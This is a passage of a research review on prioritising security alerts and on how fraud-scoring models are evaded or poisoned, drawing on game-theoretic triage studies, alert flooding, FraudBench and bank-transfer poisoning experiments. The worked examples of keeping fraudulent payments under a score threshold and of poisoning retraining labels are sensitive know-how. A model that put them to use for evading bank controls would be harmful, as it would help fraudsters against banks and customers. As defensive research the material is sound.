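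In this game, an employee weighs the benefit of looking at a record against the penalty for getting caught, and may decide not to look. Yan and colleagues tested the method on alerts from six weeks of hospital logs, with simulated offenders. Once the budget covered a little over a fifth of the usual number of alerts, every simulated offender did better by leaving the records alone, and the expected loss fell to zero. Reviewing alerts in a fixed order, with the most harmful violations first, did very badly because offenders could predict it. The same was true on a set of 1,000 credit card applications. The amount of review needed to deter everyone depends on the penalties the researchers assumed, and they did not test how sensitive their results were to such numbers.

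### A game over many rounds

GAIN and RIO both treat each review period in isolation. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models a game that continues from one period to the next, so the attacker and defender can both react to the backlog of alerts.

In the experiments, each round lasts half an hour. Ordinary activity sets off false alerts. The attacker looks at the queue and mounts one or more attacks, which add more alerts. The defender then sees the combined queue and decides how many alerts of each type to review. Each side has a limited budget per round, and every attack or review uses up part of it.

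The attacker knows much more than the defender, who sees only how many unreviewed alerts of each type are waiting. The attacker sees those numbers too, and also knows which attacks are under way, which alerts they caused and what the defender reviewed in earlier rounds. The attacker knows the defender's policy, including its probabilities, but not the outcome of the current random draw. The defender can make that draw after all the alerts have arrived and make a new one each round, so the attacker learns nothing new about the policy from past reviews.

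Reviewing any one of an attack's alerts is enough to detect it. If a type has N alerts, S of them from the attack, and the defender reviews r at random, the chance of missing the attack within that type is

C(N − S, r) / C(N, r),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. Multiplying these chances across all types gives the probability that the attack escapes. Suppose that an attack leaves two alerts in a pile of 10 and another two in a pile of 1,000. Five reviews in the small pile miss it 22% of the time, while five reviews in the large pile miss it 99% of the time. A good policy therefore looks for attacks where the queue happens to be short, which a fixed list of priorities cannot do.

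Each undetected attack costs the defender a set amount, and the attacker gains the same amount. Losses in later rounds count for slightly less. Tong and colleagues look for a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing its own, known as a Nash equilibrium. There are far too many possible policies to list, so they build up a short list for each side:

1. Start with one simple policy per side, which spreads the budget evenly.
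2. Calculate the best random mixture of the policies on each list, assuming that the other side does the same.
3. Train a neural network to find the attacker's best response to the defender's mixture, and another to find the defender's best response to the attacker's.
4. Add both responses to the lists and go back to step 2. Stop when neither response brings a noticeable improvement.

The training in step 3 uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. One network selects an action, and a second estimates how good the results will be in the long run. The defender's network takes in the number of waiting alerts and sets each alert type's share of the budget. The procedure is not guaranteed to end, but in the experiments it stopped after fewer than 15 rounds.

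### Results for network intrusion and card fraud

The network experiment used traffic recorded in 2017 on a small test network, where researchers had launched known attacks from five laptops. Suricata, a widely used open-source detection program, produced the alerts. The fraud experiment used the public set of European card payments mentioned earlier. Tong and colleagues sorted the frauds into groups, treated each group as a type of attack, and trained a classifier to raise the alerts.

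In both cases they first removed the alert types that only attacks had triggered. A SOC should always review those alerts, so the defender has no decision to make about them.

| | Network intrusion | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack and types of alert | 7 and 7 | 3 and 3 |
| Average false alerts per half-hour | about 91,800 | 96 |
| Reviews per half-hour | 500 to 1,500 | 10 to 30 |
| Compared with | Even split across types; Suricata's own priorities | Even split across types; GAIN; RIO |
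| Reduction in expected loss | About 50% against the even split | Typically at least 25% against each alternative |
| Extra loss if the defender misjudges the attacker's budget | About 5% | Less than 10% |

In the network experiment, reviewing alerts by Suricata's built-in priorities did worse than splitting reviews evenly, but in the example with databases and laptops, the fixed order did better. Which rule is better depends on the losses and on the number of alerts of each type, but both let a well-informed attacker cause greater losses than a calculated mixture does.

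GAIN and RIO were too slow for the network data. In the fraud experiment they sometimes did worse than the even split, because they plan for a single period while the attacker adapts from one period to the next.

Against a less sophisticated fraudster who went for the most valuable attacks first, RIO's losses were lower than the learned policy's, by 8% with a small review budget and 13% with a large one. With the large budget, however, a fraudster who planned carefully could make RIO's results nearly 18% worse, while the learned policy held up well.

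Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022), in *SAC-AP*, later tested a different learning algorithm on the same game and the same two datasets. Their algorithm rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. The defender's losses were up to 30% lower than with Tong and colleagues' method, but the advantage shrank as review capacity grew. In the fraud case it fell from about 21% with 10 reviews to 7% with 30, and in the network case from about 21% with 500 reviews to 5% with 1,500.

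These gains suggest that the earlier policies were some way from the best possible. They also point to a weakness of the whole approach, which is that the attacker in these experiments is a trained network too. If it has failed to find a good attack, the defence looks safer than it is. Chavali and colleagues changed the algorithm for both attacker and defender, so their comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better defence.

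### Attacks on the reviewer's attention

These games mostly leave out deliberate alert flooding. Yan and colleagues put the chance that an attacker successfully manipulates the alert counts at almost zero, because doing so would take more effort than a few undetected violations are worth. That may be true of a curious hospital employee, but not of an outsider who can set off alerts easily. In Tong and colleagues' game, the attacker can add alerts only by mounting real attacks, which use up the attacker's budget.

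*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) focuses on alert flooding. Its attacker mixes real attacks with feints, which do little damage but set off alerts. The setting is an industrial plant's control room, where an operator watches alerts as they arrive, dismisses the feints and passes real attacks to a more senior analyst.

In this model, a flood of alerts lengthens the queue and interrupts the operator, who may drop a half-finished inspection to look at the latest alert. The alerts also cause stress. Following the Yerkes–Dodson law from psychology, the model assumes that moderate stress does no harm, but that beyond some point each further alert slows the operator down. An inspection that would normally be long enough to reach a decision may then end without one.

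RADAMS, the proposed defence, keeps new alerts from interrupting the current inspection. When the operator opens an alert, it can mute up to three of the alerts that follow, for example by removing the sound or showing them in a pale colour, so that they can be handled later. It learns from the operator's results how many to mute, depending on where the opened alert came from and how critical it appears.

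The trade-off is easiest to see for an operator who jumps to every new alert that is not muted. Let μ be the average number of alerts that arrive during the time an inspection needs, and let m be the number of muted alerts. If alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance of having enough time to finish is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^m/m!).

Suppose that an inspection takes 20 seconds and an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average, so an average of two alerts arrive during each inspection (μ = 2). The operator has time to finish only 14% of inspections with no muting, but 86% if the next three alerts are muted. If a flood doubles the rate of alerts, these figures drop to 2% and 43%. They depend only on the arrival rate multiplied by the inspection time, so a tool that halved the inspection time would cancel out the flood. But muting leaves three out of every four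 alerts without immediate attention, and one of them may be the real attack.

In simulations, Huang and Zhu found that muting reduced the expected cost of an attack by between 16% and 20%, depending on the category of alert. In the standard set-up, the software learned to mute three alerts in every category, the maximum possible, so a fixed rule would have worked just as well. Adapting became useful when unfinished inspections were more expensive, and the software then muted fewer alerts after a low-criticality one.

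Muting no longer helped when a feint used a tenth as much of the attacker's budget as a real attack and feints made up more than 80% of the total. The operator did equally badly with and without it. The size of the budget in this test is part of the reason. An attacker who spends all of it on a mix with 80% feints can trigger an alert about every 3.6 seconds. A real attack takes 15 to 20 seconds to inspect, so muting three alerts does not give the operator enough time to finish.

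When a feint took half the resources of a real attack, the attacker did best with roughly equal numbers of each. Flooding at high rates also takes a lot of resources, so anything that makes convincing feints harder to produce limits the size of the flood.

No human operators took part in these simulations. Huang and Zhu based the inspection times, costs and effects of stress on earlier research and estimates. Inspections last seconds in their model, compared with 10 to 20 minutes in *SherAgent*, so the model fits a quick first look much better than a full investigation. The simulated attacker never exploits the muting, but an attacker who knew the rule might, because always muting the next three alerts is as predictable as reviewing alerts in a fixed order.

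### How realistic are the assumptions?

In these games, the attacker knows a great deal. Tong and colleagues defend this as a safe assumption, since an attacker who knows less can only do worse against the same policy. But a policy designed for the best-informed attacker can lose more than a simpler one when attackers know less. In the database and laptop example, the 5/7 mixture loses 28.6 on average whatever the attacker does. The fixed order loses nothing if the attacker goes for a database and 40 if the attacker goes for a laptop, so it is the better choice unless attackers pick laptops more than 71% of the time. An attacker who has no idea how the SOC works and simply wants the most valuable target will go for a database, and the fixed order will catch the attack.

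How much attackers know probably varies a lot. A hospital employee may have a fair idea of what the privacy office checks. An outside intruder normally cannot see the queue, but does not need to if the SOC follows the default priorities of a public rule set like the one Tong and colleagues used. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that patient, well-resourced intruders have no insight into the defence, and compares three levels of attacker knowledge. Even a well-informed attacker may not choose the best response, as in the case of the fraudster who simply took the most valuable attacks first.

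The right mixture also depends on knowing the losses. If an undetected attack on a laptop causes a loss of 80 but the SOC estimates 40, its 5/7 mixture lets the attacker gain 57.1. With the correct figure, the SOC could have held the gain to 44.4. Even the mistaken mixture is better than the fixed order, which would now lose 80. Fraud teams can estimate losses more easily, because the amount of a payment is a reasonable first estimate. For network attacks, Tong and colleagues used a public scale of technical severity, which doesn't account for a particular server's value to its owner. They tested wrong estimates of the attacker's budget but left errors in the other figures for later work.

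Simulated alert streams are another weak point. The test network had only ten ordinary desktops, so Tong and colleagues multiplied its average number of false alerts by 100 and drew the number for each period from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent random events. Under that model, an alert type that averages 7,200 alerts usually stays within about 85 of that average. Real alerts fluctuate much more. In the hospital data of Yan and colleagues, one type averaged 114 alerts with a standard deviation of 80, compared with about 11 under a Poisson distribution. Training on a smooth stream exposes a policy to few surges, which are when SOCs are most likely to fail.

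The review budgets in the network experiment are also hard to match with real staffing. If each review took 10 minutes, 1,000 reviews in half an hour would keep more than 330 analysts busy. The results make more sense for quick or automated checks. They also assume that reviewing an attack's alert always reveals the attack. The fraud experiment, with 10 to 30 reviews per half-hour, is closer to what a real team could do.

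Even if the numbers were right, a manager might refuse to use the policy. The best mixture in the example leaves two of every seven database alerts unreviewed. If one of those turned out to be a breach, the manager would have to explain why an analyst skipped a high-scoring alert and checked a laptop instead. Following the ranking would be easier to defend, even though a well-informed attacker would exploit it.

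Physical security has a precedent for openly declared random checks. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes strategies from a research centre at the University of Southern California that require the defender to act at random and announce the policy. A SOC could likewise agree in advance with its management or customers on the proportions of alerts to check, so that nobody has to justify each skipped alert afterwards.

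An organisation can also limit how randomly it chooses alerts to review. Tong and colleagues always review the types of alert that are never false, and Yan and colleagues' method lets an organisation require that certain types be reviewed first. In the example, a manager who wants nine of the ten database alerts reviewed can still use the last review on a randomly chosen laptop alert, which reduces the attacker's best gain from 40 to 36.

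## How easily can fraud be made to score as legitimate?

A fraudster who keeps a payment's score below the alert threshold avoids review altogether, however well the alerts are chosen for review. Evasion is harder than laboratory experiments often suggest. Slight changes to a model's inputs can ruin its performance in those experiments, but a fraudster cannot change most of the inputs of a payment model, and a payment that gets through still has to make money.

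### The fraudster's problem

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, describe evasion in terms of costs and gains. In simplified notation, the fraudster looks for a payment x′ such that

s(x′) < t and g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ m.

Here x is the payment the fraudster originally wanted to make, s is the score and t is the threshold for approval. The gain g is what the fraudster receives if the payment goes through, c is the cost of turning x into the new payment x′, and m is the smallest profit the fraudster will accept. The new payment must also be possible. Its amount must be positive, its card can belong to only one card network, and its features must fit an account history that the fraudster cannot rewrite.

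Suppose a bank scores transfers on two features: the amount a, in euros, and a risk rating r between 0 and 1 that the bank gives the receiving account from its own records. The invented score is

s = 0.0004 × a + 0.5 × r.

The bank approves transfers that score below 0.30 and sends the rest to a reviewer. A fraudster wants to transfer €1,000 to an account rated 0.2, but that transfer would score 0.50. The fraudster can't change the rating, so the only option is to transfer less. The attack costs the fraudster €150 in any case.

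| Rating of the receiving account | Largest transfer approved | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Just under €500 | Profit of about €350 |
| 0.5 | Just under €125 | Loss of about €25 |
| 0.6 or more | None | Loss of €150 |

At a rating of 0.5, the fraudster can evade the model but loses money by doing so. Researchers who counted only wrong decisions would record this as a successful attack.

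The fraudster probably cannot see the rating either. If half of the available receiving accounts have a rating of 0.2 and half have 0.5, a transfer of just under €500 passes half the time and earns about €100 on average after costs. But a stopped transfer may lead the bank to block the stolen account. If the fraudster could otherwise have taken another €300 from it, that risk costs €150 on average and turns the gain into a loss of about €50. Kireev and colleagues likewise suggest accounting for the risk of detection by subtracting the expected loss from the gain.

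If a fraudster's changes don't affect the gain, the profit condition becomes a spending limit equal to the gain minus the minimum profit (c ≤ g − m). With a minimum profit of €100, a fraudster would spend up to €1,900 on disguising a €2,000 fraud but only €100 on disguising a €200 one. Kireev and colleagues found that defences which treat every attack as equally important can leave a model weaker against attackers who care about profit. A bank can use this approach without knowing a fraudster's exact costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with the lowest plausible costs also withstands attackers with higher costs.

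### Why methods from image recognition transfer badly

Most evasion methods come from image recognition. They change many pixels by a tiny amount each, in whatever direction moves the model's output fastest, until the model misclassifies the object while a person sees no difference. Researchers usually judge these attacks by how little they need to change the image.

That measure means little for a payment. A change from $200 to $2,000 is large, but if the payment still passes, the fraudster is better off. Nobody looks at most approved payments, so the change does not have to be invisible. A small numerical change can also greatly alter what a record means. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan application that changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has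 changed, but the lender would now be right to refuse the loan.

Lunghi and colleagues point to a deeper difficulty, which is that the fraudster submits a payment but the model scores features derived from it. Many of these features also depend on the account's past, such as its total spending over a month. An image-style attack calculates feature values that should score as legitimate, and the fraudster must then find a payment that produces them when combined with the account's history. Such a payment may not exist. For example, an attack might call for three payments in a week with an average of €40 and a total of €200, but three payments averaging €40 add up to €120.

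The fraudster also cannot see some features, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular shop's payment terminal. And because every test requires a stolen card, the bank may retrain its model before the fraudster has learned much about it. An attacker with unlimited cards could use each one once and avoid most of these problems. Lunghi and colleagues consider an unlimited supply unrealistic, but note that nobody has established how many cards would be enough.

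### An early test on real bank data

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested evasion on about a million real online transfers from one banking group. They first tried three standard methods from image recognition, making the assumption, favorable to the attacker, that an insider could write features directly into the bank's system. Two of the methods fooled the model they were designed for at least 98% of the time, but only about 16% of these attacks also fooled another model. The third method did worse on both measures.

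They then designed an attack that works with payments. The attacker trains a stand-in for the bank's model and makes only the payments that the stand-in scores as legitimate. Even the least informed attacker has a month of the victim's transactions and an older set of transfers, in this case from the same bank. The attacker can also log in as the victim, for example through malware on the victim's device.

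The data contained no known fraud, so the researchers worked with banking experts to invent some. They trained five common types of model and also tested Banksealer, a system the bank was using. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, roughly what the bank's staff could inspect. The table compares the share of invented frauds that each detector missed in ordinary testing with the share of payments that passed when the attacker knew the least. The ranges cover three attack patterns.

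| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attacker's payments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% |
| Hybrid that learns from analysts' feedback | 10.3% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features | 53.8% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75–95% |

The random forest and XGBoost results are the most worrying, because these models caught nearly all ordinary frauds but missed most of the adapted ones. Banksealer's result is much weaker evidence about evasion, since it missed almost nine in ten frauds before anyone tried to evade it. The researchers had to keep its settings as the bank's analysts had chosen them, and these mainly treated transfers from abroad as suspicious.

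The share that passed covers only the payments the attacker went ahead with. The attacker had already dropped about 30% to 50% of the planned payments based on the stand-in model, and would have earned more if those payments could have been made safely. An attacker with a perfect copy of the bank's model was never caught, but had to give up more than 60% of the planned payments when the bank used the random forest.

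Partial knowledge helped attackers little. One attacker had the bank's own training data but did not know which features the model used, while another knew the features but had only the older data. Against the random forest, 57–59% of payments passed for the first attacker and 52–65% for the second, about the same as for the attacker with neither advantage. Keeping the features secret may therefore protect a bank less than one might expect.

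A fraudster also has to get a series of payments past the detector. When the attacker with the least knowledge planned 20 payments per victim, the random forest caught at least one payment in 93% of attacks. The figure was 84% with ten planned payments and 68% with five. Carminati and colleagues conclude that the risk of detection and prosecution makes the attack unattractive. That argument is weaker for a criminal abroad who receives the money in somebody else's account and mainly risks losing access to the victim's account.

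The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its payments date from 2012 to 2015, its frauds are invented, and the bank's models do not change during an attack. It still shows that a detector's results on ordinary fraud can be a poor guide to its results against an attacker who adapts.

Later work has reduced how much the attacker needs to know. In *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), an attacker without access to any past transactions got between 28% and 97% of 4,000 frauds past models that scored simulated card payments, depending on the model and on how many features the attacker controlled. In *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a simple model caught 92% of card frauds before the inputs were altered and 56% afterward. Of the 36 successful alterations, 34 also got past a different type of model.

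### How FraudBench changes the answer

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful current evidence because it runs the same attacks under different assumptions about what counts as a success. Its four public datasets are the European card payments mentioned earlier, online payments (IEEE-CIS), consumer loans (Lending Club), and simulated card payments (Sparkov). In the loan data, the model predicts which borrowers will fail to repay, so this tests credit risk, not payment fraud.

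They test a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of these two and logistic regression. The main attack is white-box and works only on the neural network. It may change each input by at most 0.1, which for a numerical feature is a tenth of its standard deviation. The researchers compare four versions of the test:

- In the unconstrained version, the attack may produce any record, even an impossible one.
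- In the filtered version, the researchers run the same attack and then discard the impossible records.
- In the repaired version, the attack corrects each record as it goes along. After changing a loan's amount or interest rate, for example, it recalculates the monthly instalment.
- In the restricted version, the attack also leaves alone any feature that a real attacker could not control, such as a credit agency's records.

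The main measure of performance is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the model catches. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores close to the base rate. Zeng and colleagues also count the valid records for which the attack changed the model's decision. The results below are averages over three runs on the neural network.

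| | European cards | IEEE-CIS | Loans | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.17% | 3.5% | 20% | 0.6% |
| PR-AUC without an attack | 0.683 | 0.433 | 0.308 | 0.626 |
| PR-AUC, unconstrained | 0.598 | 0.075 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| PR-AUC, restricted | Not tested | 0.412 | 0.105 | 0.501 |
| Valid changed decisions, filtered | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Valid changed decisions, repaired | Not tested | 93.7 | 2,071 | 17 |
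| Valid changed decisions, restricted | Not tested | 4.3 | 2,832.3 | 13 |

On the loan data, fewer than four successful attacks remain after impossible records are filtered out, because the attack mostly produced loans whose instalments did not match their other terms. When the attack corrects these mistakes as it goes along, thousands of valid attacks succeed. Filtering out impossible records afterwards can therefore make a model look robust when the attack was weak.

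The number of changed decisions involving valid records rises again when the attacker may change fewer features, because freezing the lender's own records means that every changed decision involves a valid record. The attack itself is no stronger. In the repaired version, 73.2% of the changed decisions involved valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed decisions in total, almost exactly the number in the restricted version.

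The online payment results support the opposite conclusion. The unconstrained attack cuts PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075, not far above a random ranking, while the restricted attack cuts it only to 0.412. In each test of roughly 11,800 payments, about four valid ones changed the model's decision. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the loan model relying heavily on what borrowers report about themselves, while the payment model relies more on features that belong to the payment company.

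This is encouraging for payment systems, but it depends on the researchers' cautious choice of which features to freeze. It may also depend on the model. In the restricted version, Zeng and colleagues report a PR-AUC of just 0.030 for the ensemble on the same payments, and they do not explain why it did so much worse than the neural network.

The comparison between types of model is even less certain. A separate black-box attack was tested on all three types, but only in its unconstrained and filtered versions. On the online payments, the neural network did better than XGBoost against the unconstrained attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.109 against 0.037. Against the filtered attack, XGBoost did better, with 0.548 against 0.432. The neural network's filtered result is almost identical to its result without an attack, so XGBoost's lead there probably reflects ordinary accuracy more than resistance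 to evasion. XGBoost, the type of model closest to what many fraud teams use, was not tested against an attack that repaired records as it ran.

The choice of attack can matter just as much, so a model that withstands one attack may still fail under another. On the European card payments, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under this black-box attack, but 0.002 under another that the researchers ran as a partial check.

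The counts of changed decisions include any valid record whose classification changed, so some may be good loans that the model newly flagged as bad. Only changes in the other direction would help an attacker. To save time, the researchers used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. For the European card data, this leaves about 5,700 payments and only around ten frauds per test, which helps explain why those results varied so much between runs.

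The limit of 0.1 on each change makes the attacks comparable, but it does not reflect how much a fraudster could change. A category such as card type is stored as zeros and ones, and a change of 0.1 is too small to switch it, so the category returns to its original value when the attack repairs the record. A real fraudster might easily use a different type of card, or change an amount by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues call their limit a first stress test and recommend that future work use costs and profits, as Kireev and colleagues do. In their own tests, adversarial training (training a model on attacked examples) helped the neural network on all three datasets that had constraints.

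### What public data leaves out

The European card payments dataset is among the most widely used in this field, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a fraudster could carry out an attack. To protect customers, its publishers replaced 28 of the 30 features with mathematical combinations of the originals. A researcher can change one of these numbers and fool a model, but cannot tell whether any real payment would produce the changed record. This is why Zeng and colleagues define no constraints for this dataset. The dataset also covers only two days in 2013, which is too short for customers' habits to change or for a bank to respond to a new type of fraud.

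Datasets with readable features still treat each payment as a separate row. In a live system, a fraudster's first payment changes the features of the next one because it adds to the account's recent total and number of payments. Stopping one payment may end the attack. Rules and spending limits can also block a payment with a low score, and an investigator can freeze an account after several payments have gone through.

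Suppose 80% of a fraudster's payments get a low score, 70% of those satisfy the bank's other rules, and the fraudster withdraws the money from 60% of the payments that pass both checks before anyone intervenes. A study that tests only the score would report an 80% success rate, but about 34% of the attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row succeed is about 0.4%.

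Public data can also make evasion look harder than it is. Researchers usually start with a fixed record and test how an attacker could change it, but a criminal with many stolen accounts can choose the ones whose normal activity already resembles the planned fraud. Criminals also trade stolen customer profiles, which may contain some of the information that researchers assume is hidden. Frauds that nobody reported appear in the data as honest payments, so the test's fraud cases leave out the ones that escaped detection most completely.

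Real transactions solve only part of this problem. Carminati and colleagues, for example, had real payments but had to invent the frauds. A bank could test its whole system with its own records, rules and investigators, but confidentiality makes such results hard to publish. Lunghi and colleagues warn that the resulting uncertainty can lead banks to underestimate or overestimate evasion. Underestimating it leaves a bank exposed, while overestimating it may lead the bank to give up accuracy for protection it does not need, and so miss more ordinary fraud or flag more honest customers.

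### When the real customer makes the payment

Fraud is hard to detect when the account holder really did make the payment, even with a model that nobody could evade. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) defines authorised push payment (APP) fraud as tricking a person into sending money to a fraudster who pretends to be a genuine payee. The customer may believe that they are buying a car, making an investment or helping a new partner.

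These scams account for a growing share of fraud losses in the UK. According to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026), APP losses rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorised payments fell 5% to £703.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports APP losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier and 48% of the £659.5 million total.

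A feature is evidence of fraud only if it is more common in fraudulent payments than in honest ones. In a hypothetical example, one payment in 1,000 is a theft, and an unfamiliar device appears in 80% of thefts but only 2% of honest payments. An unfamiliar device then raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to about 4%. In a scam, the customer pays from their own phone, so an unfamiliar device is no more common than in honest payments. Checking the device therefore doesn't help to detect the scam, and neither does checking for the correct password or an approval in the banking app.

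Some clues remain, such as a large payment to a new recipient, but honest customers also make such payments when they buy a car or pay a builder. Suppose 60% of scams and 3% of honest payments fit this pattern. With the same base rate, a payment that fits it has about a 2% chance of being a scam. If the bank stops every such payment, it will interrupt about 50 honest customers for each scam it finds.

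Many scams do not involve a large payment. Open Banking (2026) reports that authorised push payment (APP) fraud makes up more than two-thirds of fraud cases in payments that customers start through connected apps and websites. The average loss per case fell to £676 in early 2026, an amount that would not look unusual on many accounts.

Much of the evidence is also outside the bank. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) says that the fraudster has often been in contact with the victim for a long time, on social media or elsewhere, before any payment. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, has an interest in making this point because it is campaigning for technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud, but a payment model still cannot use conversations the bank has never seen.

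UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and went to their bank branch after the roofers asked for another £15,000. A member of staff became suspicious and called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van. The earlier payments had gone through a chip-and-PIN machine and contained little to distinguish a scam from an expensive repair. The customers' explanation gave the staff member much more information.

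Banks try to get the same kind of information by contacting customers about suspicious payments. This is difficult, according to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), because customers reveal the story bit by bit, and their accounts of the same scam differ in detail, style and emotional state. The bank has to work out what is happening from incomplete answers. The paper proposes a system that learns from large numbers of scam reports to recognise the type of scam early in the conversation. A bank can start that conversation only once it suspects the payment.

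When such a payment passes, it is a false negative but not evasion, because the fraudster has deceived the customer and may know nothing about the model. A score designed to detect someone else using the account can correctly indicate that the customer is making the payment and still miss the scam. Making the model more resistant to altered inputs would not help, because nobody has altered them. If the fraudster also coaches the victim to avoid the bank's checks, that coaching is evasion.

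British banks have a strong reason to detect more of these scams because they have had to reimburse many APP losses since October 2024. UK Finance reports that victims recovered 88% of eligible losses in the first year. Criminals may be attempting more scams, so the rise in losses does not prove that scores are getting worse. Some scams are also harder to stop than others. In 2025, losses from criminals posing as banks, police or company executives fell to record lows, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs.

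## Can past decisions and training data be turned against the score?

A wrong label can do more lasting damage than evasion, which leaves the model unchanged and has to be repeated with every new attack. People or automatic rules label events, the labels are used to train the model or are added to its record of past decisions, and the model's scores then determine which events people see next. If a wrong label leads the system to close similar alerts, analysts never see the evidence that would correct it.

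### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose a SOC scores a rare type of alert by the share of human decisions on such alerts over the past 30 days that led to an investigation. The system closes any alert that scores below 0.18. In the past 30 days, analysts have handled five of these alerts and investigated one, and now a sixth arrives from a real intrusion.

| Situation | Human decisions on record | Investigations | Score | Next alert of this type |
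|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sixth alert | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | Goes to an analyst |
| If the analyst investigates the sixth alert | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | Goes to an analyst |
| If the analyst marks it harmless by mistake | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | Closes automatically |
| Later, when the one old investigation drops out of the record | 5 | 0 | 0 | Closes automatically |

After the mistake, the system closes the seventh alert, the eighth and every later one. These closures add no human decisions to the record, so nothing raises the score again. The score drops to zero once the earlier investigation is more than 30 days old, although nobody has looked at an alert of this type in the meantime. The correction has to come from outside the loop, for example from a spot check of closed alerts or someone who notices the damage.

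Rare alerts are the most vulnerable because it takes fewer mistakes to change their scores. If the record held 500 decisions, 100 of them investigations, the score would also start at 0.20, but it would take 56 mistakes to push it below 0.18. Real queues contain many rare types. The six months of Sophos data behind AACT, the company's auto-closure system, include 4,002 categories of alert. Of these, 1,756 together make up 0.2% of the alerts, an average of fewer than two each, although badly formatted alert titles created some of these categories.

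AACT is more robust than the simple rule in the example because it also uses decisions from other customers and past decisions about the users and machines involved. But it has a similar weakness when analysts have made no decisions on a category at a customer in the period. Turcotte and colleagues then set the category's investigation rate to zero, the same value as for a category that analysts always dismiss. The model has other inputs that can help distinguish the two cases, such as how long ago the category last appeared.

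A wrong label enters AACT's running record within minutes and immediately influences live scores. It can also enter the training data, but according to Turcotte and colleagues, the customer has usually reported the mistake by then and Sophos has corrected it. This safeguard probably works better for harmless activity that an analyst investigated than for real threats that an analyst dismissed. Sophos sends its investigations to the customer, who can object to an unnecessary one but has much less reason to look at a dismissed alert.

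Excluding the alerts that AACT had closed itself removed 728,834 of the roughly 1.2 million alerts from the training data. It also skewed the data toward alerts that analysts had investigated, which made up 34% of the remaining alerts but only 13% of the full set. Sophos samples some closed alerts for human review, which puts some alerts of the kind AACT closes back into the training data.

In some SOCs, a wrong label may affect more than the score. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts' feedback as shaping both later filtering and detector tuning, so a mistaken label could eventually cause a detector to raise fewer alerts.

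### Poisoning, mistakes, gaps and change

Deliberate poisoning is only one reason a score may fall, for example from 0.20 to 0.05 over a few months for logins from an unfamiliar country.

| Cause | What happened | State of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate poisoning | An intruder caused a series of innocent-looking logins to get analysts used to dismissing them | The labels mislead the model, as the intruder intended |
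| Honest labelling errors | Overworked analysts dismissed several real break-ins | Some labels are wrong, but nobody planned it |
| Missing labels | The system closed most of these alerts and nobody checked them | The record contains no evidence about the closed alerts |
| Changed behaviour | The company opened an office abroad, so most of these logins are now legitimate | The new labels are correct and the old ones are out of date |

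An analyst can't tell from the score alone which of these happened, and the remedies differ. A second analyst can correct honest errors by rechecking labels, but rechecking doesn't help with events that nobody labelled, and it may not expose poisoning. If the intruder's early logins did no harm, an analyst who labelled them harmless was right about each one, but those labels still lowered the score for the later, harmful login.

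Retraining on recent data is the usual answer to changed behaviour. It also brings poisoned data into the model sooner.

### A poisoning experiment with bank transfers

Fraud teams retrain their models often because customers' spending habits change. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested how much a thief could gain by poisoning the data used for retraining. As far as they knew, nobody had studied poisoning in fraud detection before. Three of them had also worked on the evasion tests by Carminati and colleagues.

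The simulated bank held about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, made between October 2014 and February 2015. The honest transfers were real, but at most 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds were. The researchers generated the other frauds with a procedure that banking experts had checked.

Paladini and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the accounts of 30 customers, for example with malware, and can watch their payments and make new ones. The attacker also trains a stand-in for the bank's model on an older set of transfers from the same bank. The researchers concede that such data would be hard to get.

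The attacker cannot set any labels, but the bank unintentionally mislabels missed fraud when it retrains its model. It retrains every one or two weeks and counts a payment as legitimate if the model did not flag it. Recent payments carry more weight. A payment made t hours ago has the weight e^(−t/4380), so one from two weeks ago counts 93% as much as one made today, and one from six months ago counts 37% as much. A fraud that the model missed last week therefore has almost full weight as an example of legitimate behaviour.

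The attack lasts two months. It starts with payments that resemble the customer's own and moves on to larger ones. If the model flags a payment, the bank protects that customer and the attacker gets nothing more from the account.

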